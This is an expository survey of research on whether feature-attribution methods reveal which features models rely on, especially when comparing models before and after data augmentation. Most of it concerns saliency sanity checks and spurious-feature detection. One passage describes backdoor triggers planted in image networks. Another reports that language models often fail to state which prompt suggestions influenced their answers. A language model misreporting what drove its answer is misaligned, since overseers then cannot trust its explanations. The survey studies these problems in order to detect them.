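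Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and used attributions to predict how the output would respond to moderate changes in one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. The tests gave an advantage to methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input. Comparing attributions assumes that two models with similar attributions tend to respond similarly, which the experiments didn't test. The results make that assumption doubtful for SHAP and integrated gradients but don't refute it.

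Another reply is that real models are not arbitrarily complex. Günther and colleagues examine when limits on complexity make an explanation informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample that the explained prediction alone would have allowed. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the slope has a known limit. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. Explaining any finite number of additional inputs doesn't make the uninformative cases informative.

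Informative explanations may still contain very little information. The proof for trees of depth $K$ uses samples with more than $2^K$ points, and $2^K$ is only 8 for a tree of depth 3. But a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to one tree of depth up to 600, and no data set has $2^{600}$ rows. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They also require certainty before ruling out a model, and leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work.

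Testing the model on changed inputs can supply the missing information. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if we know a limit on how fast the output can change, enough random changes to a feature will reveal any dependence above a chosen size, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change in a group of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. Their theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients still applies under the same limit on the output.

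### Inferences that remain valid

If both models are linear, matching attributions show that they rely on the same evidence. Each score is a feature's weight times its difference from a reference value, so the scores on one input where every feature differs from its reference determine all the weights. If those scores match, the models have the same weights and respond identically to any change in the input.

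If both models add up separate functions of their features, equal SHAP or integrated gradients scores computed with the same single reference value imply only that moving the feature from that value to its actual value changes both outputs by the same amount. The models may still respond differently to other values of the feature, as $f$ and $g$ show.

Equal gradients imply nearly equal responses to sufficiently small changes. If the slope of each model changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of the feature, the two models' responses to a change of $t$ differ by at most $\beta t^2$. With $\beta = 4$ and $t = 0.1$, the difference can't exceed 0.04. Without a value for $\beta$, the developer can't calculate how small a change must be to keep the difference within a given limit.

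Zero scores can show that a model does not rely on a feature, but only if the developer also computes them for points outside the original data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function on a ring of data points that depends on a feature whose interventional SHAP value is zero at every point. They proved that if the value is zero for every combination of observed feature values, including combinations absent from the data, changing the feature has no effect on the output for any of those combinations. The converse also holds, so a single nonzero value proves that the model relies on the feature for at least some of these combinations.

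A developer can sample such combinations by shuffling each column of the table separately before computing SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that a small average score on the shuffled data means the feature has little effect on the output there, even if KernelSHAP approximates the exact values poorly. Suppose the studio's name has a large average score in the original model and one close to zero after counterfactual augmentation, both computed on the same shuffled reviews. The developer can then conclude that the augmented model has largely stopped relying on the name. Two equally large scores would show that both models rely on the name, but the models could still respond to it differently.

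## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Mathematical proofs can show that attributions may mislead a developer about what a model relies on, but not how often this happens in practice. To find out, researchers build models whose reliance they already know and check whether attributions reveal it. In some experiments they destroy what a network has learned, which should change its attributions. In others they train a network to rely on a planted signal, which the attributions should then highlight.

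### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attribution maps with the original ones at each stage. One of the networks, Inception v3, ranked the correct ImageNet class in its top five for 93.9% of test images. With random weights it can no longer classify images, so a map that describes what it learned should change completely.

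Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the trained weights were replaced, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until they fitted more than 95% of the training examples. The networks had only memorised the labels and did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit.

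If a guided backpropagation map stays much the same after the network loses everything it has learned, it will probably also stay much the same after the smaller change of adding training examples. A developer who used guided backpropagation to compare an original and an augmented model would therefore see the same features highlighted after almost any augmentation.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the similarity measure. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, the maps from trained and randomised networks remained similar. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

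Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, or by its difference from the reference input, so a black pixel scores zero in every model when the reference is black. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black, and two models give the other 20% unrelated scores that are positive as often as negative. Spearman's correlation between the absolute scores is still about 0.98, because the black pixels all tie for the lowest score in both models. The correlation between the signed scores is 0. A developer can avoid this false agreement by keeping the signs or by leaving out pixels that equal the reference.

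*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a similar pattern. For every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, the attributions changed when the model's weights were randomised.

### Why some maps copy the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain how a map can look sensible when the weights are random. Take a network with one hidden layer,

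$$f(x) = \sum_i v_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x) .$$

Hidden unit $i$ is active only if $w_i \cdot x > 0$, i.e. if the angle between its weight vector $w_i$ and the input $x$ is less than 90°. The gradient is the sum of $v_i w_i over the active units. If the weights are random, about half of the $v_i$ are negative, so the terms largely cancel and the gradient looks like noise.

Guided backpropagation discards the terms with negative $v_i$ and keeps

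$$\sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot x > 0,\; v_i > 0} v_i w_i .$$

All the remaining $w_i$ point within 90 degrees of the input $x$. If random weights point in every direction equally often, their components perpendicular to $x$ cancel and the sum points almost exactly along $x$, so the map is roughly a copy of the input image. Zheng and colleagues proved this for a sufficiently large hidden layer and argue that the alignment carries over from layer to layer in deeper networks. Some other methods that discard negative terms, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, copy the input for the same reason.

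In a trained network the copy was less complete, keeping the edges of a bird but losing the leaves and branches behind it. When Zheng and colleagues set many weights to zero instead of randomising them, the maps also lost much of their content. A change in guided backpropagation's maps may therefore be informative, but their stability is weak evidence that the model still relies on the same features.

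The choice of images also affects the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation and ordinary backpropagation both passed this version of the test. If a picture contains only one object, a map that highlights it looks right for almost any model. Pictures with several things that a model might use are therefore more informative for comparing models trained with and without augmentation.

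Passing such a test shows only that a map depends on the weights. A method that used the weights as a random seed to generate a map of pure noise would also pass. To test whether a map points to the right features, researchers need a model that they know relies on a particular feature.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such models in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only.

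They then checked whether the models had learned to use the signal. They took images that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to that class. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% for every signal and class.

They trained five copies of each kind of model and explained them with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They measured the visual similarity of two maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical maps. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hand X-rays, and the ideal map in it highlights only the planted signal.

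| Maps compared | Tag: gradient | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and ideal map, signal present | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal models, signal absent | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models, signal present | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Normal model and ideal map, signal present | 0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

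When the image contained the tag, the spurious model's attributions highlighted it fairly well. For the blur, every method failed on all three data sets, with similarities to the ideal map between 0.13 and 0.35. Guided backpropagation was the best method for the tag on the hand X-rays and the worst for the blur, probably because it highlights edges, which a tag adds and a blur removes.

The second row is close to a developer's usual comparison, between two models' attributions for the same ordinary images. Guided backpropagation gave a similarity of 0.75, although adding a tag would nearly always change one model's answer and hardly ever the other's. From that score, a developer could easily have concluded that the two models relied on the same evidence.

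The gradient's similarity of 0.37 is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal, but by their own rule of thumb, 0.37 means that the maps looked quite different. They do not report how similar the maps from two normal models were. If that figure was also about 0.37, retraining alone explains the difference. If it was 0.8, the gradient maps reflected the change in the model, even though nobody could have told from the map of an untagged image that a tag was the cause.

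The methods also produced false positives. On tagged images, the normal model's plain gradient map had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map, not far below the spurious model's 0.65. On the dog photographs, the normal model scored higher than the spurious model, 0.76 against 0.71, so its gradient map matched the tag better even though it had not learned to use the tag.

Some of these alarms may be partly justified. A tag may lower a normal model's confidence without changing its answer, and the switching test doesn't detect such shifts. The similarity index also counts areas where both maps are blank as agreement, and an ideal map for a small tag is mostly blank, so a map could get a moderate score without highlighting the tag. A useful baseline would be a map from a model trained without tags, with the tag's area of the map blanked out.

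Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could use the explanations by asking 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating for a spurious model was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Telling participants about possible spurious signals did not lower the SmoothGrad rating. The median was 2 only among participants who had both this warning and TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to concepts the user specifies.

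Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners who suspect that a model relies on a visible signal to explain its output on images that contain the signal, for the class linked to it. In augmentation, a generator may leave a faint texture in its synthetic images. Real test photographs don't contain this texture, so comparing attributions on them may not reveal whether the augmented model has learned to use it. The developer should therefore also compare the models on synthetic images that neither saw in training.

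### Gradients that point to where the digit might have been

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. They computed gradients for every image in a data set and made two altered copies of the data. One kept only the top $k$% of pixels in each image, the other kept only the bottom $k$%, and both set the remaining pixels to zero. They then trained a new network on each copy and computed

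$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%) .$$

Random attributions give 0 on average. A negative value means that the pixels with the smallest gradients carried more information about the class.

For simple networks, DiffROAR was positive on images of house numbers, but on photographs of clothing it was about the same as for random attributions. For the larger ResNets, it was negative on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below about 40. Adversarially trained networks had positive values on all four data sets. If a developer adds adversarial examples to the training data, the gradient may therefore be a fairly good guide to the augmented model but a poor one to the original.

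DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the selected pixels, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this network may not use the same features as the first. So they also built BlockMNIST, a data set in which they knew the answer. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

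Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet their gradients highlighted both the digit and the square pattern, as did integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on a version of the images with the digit always at the top, all the methods highlighted only the digit.

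They call this effect feature leakage, because the attribution for one image includes places where the digit appears in other images. They also proved that it can occur in a simplified setting, where the signal may appear in any block in the first half of an input but never in the second half. One optimal classifier in this setting has a gradient that is equally large in every block that could have held the signal and zero in the rest.

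The gradient may be right here, because drawing part of a digit over the square pattern might well change the output. But a developer who reads the map as a list of the parts that led to this prediction would wrongly conclude that the pattern was one of them.

Augmentation can create this leakage. Suppose the original images always have the digit at the top, and the developer adds copies with the blocks swapped. For an image with the digit at the top, the original model's map will highlight only the digit, and the augmented model's map will highlight both blocks. The comparison will show a large change, although both models classify this image by its digit. The models do differ on images with the digit at the bottom, where networks that had seen digits only at the top were about 55% accurate, barely better than guessing.

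### Finding shortcuts with three models

Attributions were more successful in Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, which introduces a method called OSCAR. A shortcut here means a spurious feature. OSCAR compares attributions from three models:

- a test model, trained on data that may contain a shortcut
- a balanced model, trained for the same task on data in which the shortcut predicts little or nothing
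- an attribute model, trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a person's sex

In one experiment, the task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The test model was trained on 10,000 photographs, with 4,975 of blond women, 4,975 of non-blond men, and only 25 each of blond men and non-blond women. A model could therefore get nearly every training example right by recognising gender. In the other experiments, the tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The shortcut in both was the patient's sex.

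OSCAR divides each Grad-CAM map into regions and ranks the regions by their average score. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per model. Simply correlating the test model's ranking with the attribute model's could mislead, because all three models may rank the middle of a face above the corners of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes what both rankings share with the balanced model. With $T$, $A$ and $B$ for the test, attribute and balanced models,

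$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}} .$$

If the test and attribute models correlate at 0.6 and each correlates at 0.7 with the balanced model, the partial correlation is only 0.22.

Achara and colleagues found much higher partial correlations. For ResNet50, the correlations were 0.96–0.97 on CelebA, 0.90–0.92 on the chest X-rays and 0.89 on the brain scans. For InceptionV3, they were 0.85–0.86 on CelebA and 0.76–0.80 on the chest X-rays.

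The researchers then weakened the shortcut by raising the share of training images that contradicted it, such as blond men, in steps from 0.5% to 40%. Accuracy rose in the group the models classified least accurately, and the partial correlation fell to about zero on the chest X-rays and below zero on CelebA. The simple correlation between the test and attribute models changed less, and hardly at all on the chest X-rays. So in these experiments, which resemble counterfactual augmentation, the partial correlation followed the change in the models' behaviour.

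Achara and colleagues also used the rankings to alter the test model. Inside the network, they reduced the influence of regions that matched the attribute model and increased the influence of regions that matched the balanced one. As a control, they repeated this with shuffled maps. The table shows accuracy for the group in which it was lowest.

| Network and data | Unaltered | OSCAR map | Shuffled map (average) |
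|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CelebA | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, CelebA | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is good evidence that OSCAR found regions that mattered to the model's decisions. OSCAR was much less useful on the chest X-rays, despite the high correlations. Achara and colleagues suggest that signs of fluid appear in different places in different patients, so no fixed map can separate them from signs of sex.

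Several features of the design probably help. The balanced and attribute models show what attributions look like with and without the shortcut, so OSCAR can detect whether the test model has moved towards the shortcut, not just whether it has moved. Averaging over regions removes much of the noise in individual pixels, and taking the median rank over a whole test set reduces it further. The partial correlations remained stable when the researchers retrained the models with different seeds.

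A developer could use this design to check synthetic images. The original model would be the baseline, the augmented model would be the test model, and the third model would learn to tell real images from synthetic ones. If the augmented model's ranking had moved towards the third model's, the augmented model might be relying on traces left by the generator. Such reliance is most likely when the synthetic images all belong to one class, because the traces then predict the label.

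The design also has limitations. The developer has to suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it, and the images have to line up, as cropped faces do. A median over the whole test set can miss a shortcut that affects only a few images. The significance tests probably overstate the significance of the results, because they treat regions as independent when shuffling them. ResNet50's Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells, but Achara and colleagues stretched it and cut it into as many as 784 regions, so neighbouring regions contain much of the same information.

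### Planting a change to test the comparison

These experiments suggest how developers can test their own attribution comparison before trusting it. They can plant a signal through the augmentation, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether the comparison shows a change.

Suppose a developer adds generated film reviews to a training set. In one version, the word "yesterday" appears in every favourable generated review and in no unfavourable one. In a second version, it appears in half of each. The word predicts the label only in the first version, but it is equally common in both, so its frequency and novelty can't explain a difference between them. The developer trains several copies of the model on each version and inserts "yesterday" into held-out reviews. The score for "favourable" should rise clearly in the first group of models and hardly at all in the second.

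The developer then compares both groups with the original model, using the same attribution method, settings and threshold as in the real comparison. Some of the test reviews should contain the planted word. A useful comparison will show greater reliance on "yesterday" in the first group but not in the second. To find out how small a change the comparison can detect, the developer can plant the word in only some of the favourable reviews, as Achara and colleagues varied the strength of their shortcuts.

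The two groups give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, which determine how strongly a result of "no change" counts as evidence against a shortcut. Suppose the comparison reports a change for 80% of the models that use the word and 10% of those that don't. A result of "no change" then multiplies the odds that augmentation introduced a similar shortcut by $0.2/0.9 = 0.22$, so a developer who had put the probability at 30% should lower it to 9%. If the rates were 60% and 50%, the probability would fall only to 26%.

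The developer needs a fair number of models to estimate these rates. Even if the comparison detected the word in ten out of ten models, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

The calculation assumes that a real shortcut is as easy to detect as the planted one, but it is often harder. In the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation scored 0.81 for the tag and 0.13 for the blur. Success with a tag is therefore weak evidence that a comparison can detect a signal spread across the image. A failure is more informative, because a comparison that misses a strong, visible signal is unlikely to find a faint one of the same kind.

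Signals also differ in how they affect a decision. Zheng and colleagues studied four backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give an answer the attacker chose. Each worked more than 99% of the time. To test whether the highlighted information was enough for the decision, they fed the attribution maps back into the network as if they were images. It was generally enough for two of the backdoors, including BadNet, but not for the other two. Of those, one distorts the image and the other uses a different trigger for every picture, so their effects depend on the rest of the image.

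Ordinary images produced both patterns, but most tests of attribution methods use BadNet or a variant of it, so they cover only features that work without context. A developer should plant several kinds of signal, such as a small mark, a faint texture across the whole image, and a mark that predicts the label only when a certain object is present.

Planted signals are also usually easier to detect than real ones because they predict the label almost perfectly and are unrelated to the genuine features. A real shortcut may predict the label only slightly better than chance and overlap with features that the model should use. The developer can make the test more realistic by planting a weaker signal that correlates with a genuine feature.

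Finally, a developer who knows that the planted word is "yesterday" will look for it, but in a real comparison the developer won't know which word to look for. A colleague should therefore choose and plant the signal, mix the affected models with unaffected ones, and reveal which is which only after the developer has recorded a judgment on each model.

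## Changing features directly to test reliance

A developer can edit a feature, run both models on the edited inputs, and compare how much their outputs change, instead of inferring reliance from attribution scores. This applies the definition of reliance directly, so it avoids the impossibility results for SHAP and integrated gradients. However, it raises new problems, such as choosing which features to edit and making sure the edited inputs are realistic.

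### When two models count as similar

The idea of mechanistic similarity comes from Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They assume that independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each input. An intervention sets one factor to a new value and leaves the others alone. A model $f$ is invariant to interventions on factor $i$ if

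$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(D_{i \leftarrow \alpha})\big),$$

where $D$ is the data, $D_{i \leftarrow \alpha}$ is the same data with factor $i$ set to $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's average loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if, out of a given list of interventions, they are invariant to exactly the same ones.

For the toy film-review classifier, the list might include swapping the opinion word and adding or removing the studio's name. The original model gives 2 points for "excellent", 1 for "Meridian" and −2 for "dull". Removing the name from "A film from Meridian" lowers the total from 1 to 0, so the model no longer classifies the review as favourable and is therefore not invariant to the name. If counterfactual augmentation reduces the name's weight to 0, the augmented model is invariant to it, and the two models are dissimilar,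 as the developer intended.

Suppose augmentation instead raises the name's weight to 3. Both interventions now change both models' outputs, so the models count as similar if the developer records only whether outputs change. Yet "A dull film from Meridian" scores −1 in the original model and 1 in the augmented one, which classifies it as favourable. The developer should therefore also record how much the outputs change. Average loss can stay the same even when the model uses the name, if removing the name corrects as many classifications as it makes wrong.

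Lubana and colleagues trained some networks on photographs with a small box whose position indicated the class, and others on photographs without boxes. They tested both kinds of network on images with the box, without it, with it in a random position, and with it in place over a random photograph. Randomising the box's position greatly reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with boxes and left the others' accuracy unchanged. They also found that fine-tuning a network on clean data can fail to remove its reliance on a spurious feature. A developer who fine-tunes the original model on augmented data, instead of training a new one, may therefore change the model's reliance less than expected.

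### Spider webs and polka dots

Developers often don't know which features augmentation will affect. In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) devised a way to find candidate features and used it to study a routine augmentation. They trained two groups of ResNet-18 networks on LIVING17, a set of animal photographs from ImageNet, one with random crops and horizontal flips and the other without. All other settings were the same. Average accuracy was 89% with augmentation and 81% without. Comparing groups instead of single networks kept chance differences between training runs from looking like effects of augmentation.

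To find candidate features, they used training-data attribution. For each group, they trained many networks on random subsets of the training photographs. For each test photograph $x$, they then fitted a linear model that predicts a network's output from the subset $S'$ it was trained on:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, S')] \approx \theta_x \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S'} .$$

The vector $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$ has a 1 for every training photograph in the subset and a 0 for every other one, so each entry of $\theta_x$ estimates how much one training photograph affects the prediction for $x$. They scaled these vectors to length 1. From the vector for the augmented networks, $\theta^{(1)}$, they then removed the part it shares with the vector for the others, $\theta^{(2)}$:

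$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \big(\theta^{(1)} \cdot \theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)} .$$

Suppose there are only two training photographs, a spider on a web and a spider on a leaf. If the vectors are (0.8, 0.6) with augmentation and (0, 1) without it, the remainder is (0.8, 0), which is nonzero only for the spider on the web.

Shah and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the remainders for all test photographs varied most. They looked at the test photographs that best matched each direction. One set showed spiders on webs, and another showed salamanders with yellow and black polka dots. This suggested that the augmented networks relied more on webs and dots, so the researchers laid each pattern over test photographs at 30% opacity and measured the change in average confidence.

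| Pattern added | Class | Change with augmentation | Change without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | "spider" | +11 points | +1 point |
| Yellow polka dots | "salamander" | +14 points | +2 points |

Elsewhere, the paper reports the first figure as 13 and as 15 points, both times compared with 1 point without augmentation. Stronger overlays widened both gaps.

Crops and flips thus made the networks more accurate but also more reliant on webs, a spurious feature because a web is not part of a spider. This is possibly because a random crop sometimes cuts out the spider and keeps the web, while the label remains "spider". Nobody had added the webs to the images artificially, so the result shows that augmentation can increase reliance on a spurious feature in ordinary data.

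A photograph with a faint web all over it is unusual, and the augmented networks might respond more strongly to any overlaid pattern. A control, such as a wire mesh at the same opacity, would help to rule this out. If the networks are responding to the web itself, the mesh should raise confidence in "spider" much less than the web does.

Shah and colleagues got similar directions from the method when they used only test photographs on which the two groups made the same prediction, so checking for disagreements would not have been enough to find the features. They also found that training settings can change reliance. On CIFAR-10, a small pattern resembling windows raised confidence in "truck" by 7 points in networks trained with small steps and large batches, but by only 2 points in networks trained with large steps and small batches. A developer who changes both these settings and the data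 can't tell which change affected the model's reliance.

### Edits that are meant to change reliance

Counterfactual augmentation is meant to change which features a model relies on, so unchanged attributions would be a sign of failure. Direct tests can show whether that change took place. In the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected, linear classifiers trained on the originals treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Both words stopped predicting the label once the researchers added the edited reviews to the training data, although nobody had listed the spurious words in advance.

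Including edited reviews in the training data raised accuracy on edited reviews even when the total number of training reviews stayed the same. A support vector machine trained on 3,400 original reviews correctly classified 54.3% of the edited ones, while one trained on 3,400 reviews, both original and edited, correctly classified 87.3%. Accuracy on original reviews fell only from 85.1% to 83.7%.

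Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a reason why models use words like "horror". In their simplest model, an outcome depends only on $x_1$, while $x_2$ shares a cause with $x_1$. A regression on exact measurements gives $x_2$ no weight. If every effect has size 1 and every source of variation has variance 1, measuring $x_1$ with noise of variance 1 changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.2). A classifier that detects opinions imperfectly is in a similar position, so it also uses the genre. Deliberately setting $x_1$ breaks its link with the shared cause, so $x_2$ loses its weight even if the noise remains.

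The same mechanism can make the model ignore features it should use. Suppose favourable reviews often contain both "excellent" and "gripping", and the editors only replace "excellent" with "dull". "Gripping" then occurs equally often in both classes, and the classifier learns to ignore it just as it ignores "Meridian". *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) proves for a linear model that such incomplete edits can be worse than no augmentation. In its set-up, if the edited features carry a quarter of the genuine signal, the augmented model's mean squared difference from an ideal model is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

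They found the same problem in a language task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each row below is a model trained on 1,400 examples, and each column is its accuracy on one type of edit, averaged over five seeds.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
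| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type but reduced it on the others, though not always. On a set of yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words also improved accuracy on most other edits. With the total number of examples fixed, training on more types of edit improved accuracy on a different data set.

Edited data can even strengthen a spurious feature. Workers often turned a sentence into a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", which made negation a better predictor of "contradiction". On test examples that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Because a changed attribution is not enough after counterfactual augmentation, the developer also needs to check that reliance on the spurious feature has fallen, that other genuine features still matter, and that no new shortcut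 has appeared.

For images, a generator can make the edits. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs. Patients with a lot of fluid are often too weak to stand, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down and from the front. They simulated ten strengths of this link between view and diagnosis in the training data, then used a generator to switch the view. This changed the classifiers' diagnosis for 11% of images when the training data had no link and 47% when the link was strongest. The classifiers' AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it revealed little of this reliance on view.

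Xing and colleagues then added view-flipped images to the training data. When the link between view and diagnosis was strongest, 11.5% of diagnoses changed, compared with 59.3% for an untreated classifier in the same comparison. Neither duplicating the rare combinations of view and diagnosis nor standard augmentation with crops, rotations and colour changes kept the share near its unbiased level.

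### Removing context from a language model's prompt

With a language model, the feature under test can be a whole piece of context, such as a user's suggested answer or a retrieved passage. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) run the model once with the suggestion in the prompt and four times without it. They count the suggestion as influential if the first answer matches it and at most one of the other four does. They count it as non-influential if the first answer doesn't match, or if at least three of the others do. They leave out cases where the first answer and exactly two of the others match.

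Four runs are too few to judge a single answer reliably. Suppose the model gives a certain answer half the time, whether or not a user suggests it. When its first answer matches the suggestion, the test will label the suggestion influential 31% of the time, non-influential 31% of the time, and undecided the rest of the time. A developer testing a single prompt needs more runs, although errors matter less in averages over many questions.

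Zhou and colleagues used the test to check whether models' answers name what influenced them. Each answer had to end with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". They scored these lines by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so chance is 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference.

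The researchers' training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses, corrects the last line according to the removal test, and fine-tunes the model on the result. CREDIT raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached 0.85–0.90. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning worked less well, with balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final answer. The types of information covered in training also mattered, as Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for information from software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53 after training on user suggestions alone.

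CREDIT changed the model's stated reasons far more than its answers. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B was right 59% of the time before training and 57% afterwards. When the suggestion was correct, the figures were 87% and 86%. A developer who compared only the stated reasons might have concluded that the model now relied on different evidence. Repeating the removal test on both versions would directly test whether it did.

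### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a circuit, a part of a network that performs a task, and try to work out what each component computes. If the original and augmented models contained the same circuit, a developer might conclude that they rely on the same evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a network has only one such explanation.

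They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is "either input, but not both". Another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates for each circuit.

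They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that matched each algorithm's steps, meaning that changing the units had the same effect on the output as changing the steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 such matches in total.

A developer who finds different circuits in the original and augmented models may therefore have found two of many that both models contain. The developer should check whether each circuit also works in the other model before concluding that augmentation changed the computation.

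These networks were far smaller than any in practical use, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might behave differently. In their experiments, however, the median number of circuit interpretations grew with network size, from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps to control it. This view suits a developer who mainly wants to know how the outputs respond to a change.

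In large models, researchers can't test every circuit, so the one they find also depends on how they search. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis of GPT-2 small, an older language model, using only options from published software. The model's task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to" with the right name. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale summarised each circuit by its size and by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

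Two combinations chosen at random gave different summaries 73.2% of the time. The most common summary, a large circuit in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the results, and the next, a small circuit in the late layers, for 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by layer, they still disagreed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches did find some real structure.

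The study covers one model and one task, and over half of the combinations of settings produced no circuit, which may have skewed the sample. Even so, a developer who compares circuits before and after augmentation should use the same settings for both models and repeat the comparison with several other reasonable settings. If a change appears under only one combination, it may come from the analysis rather than the model.

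### What an edit can miss

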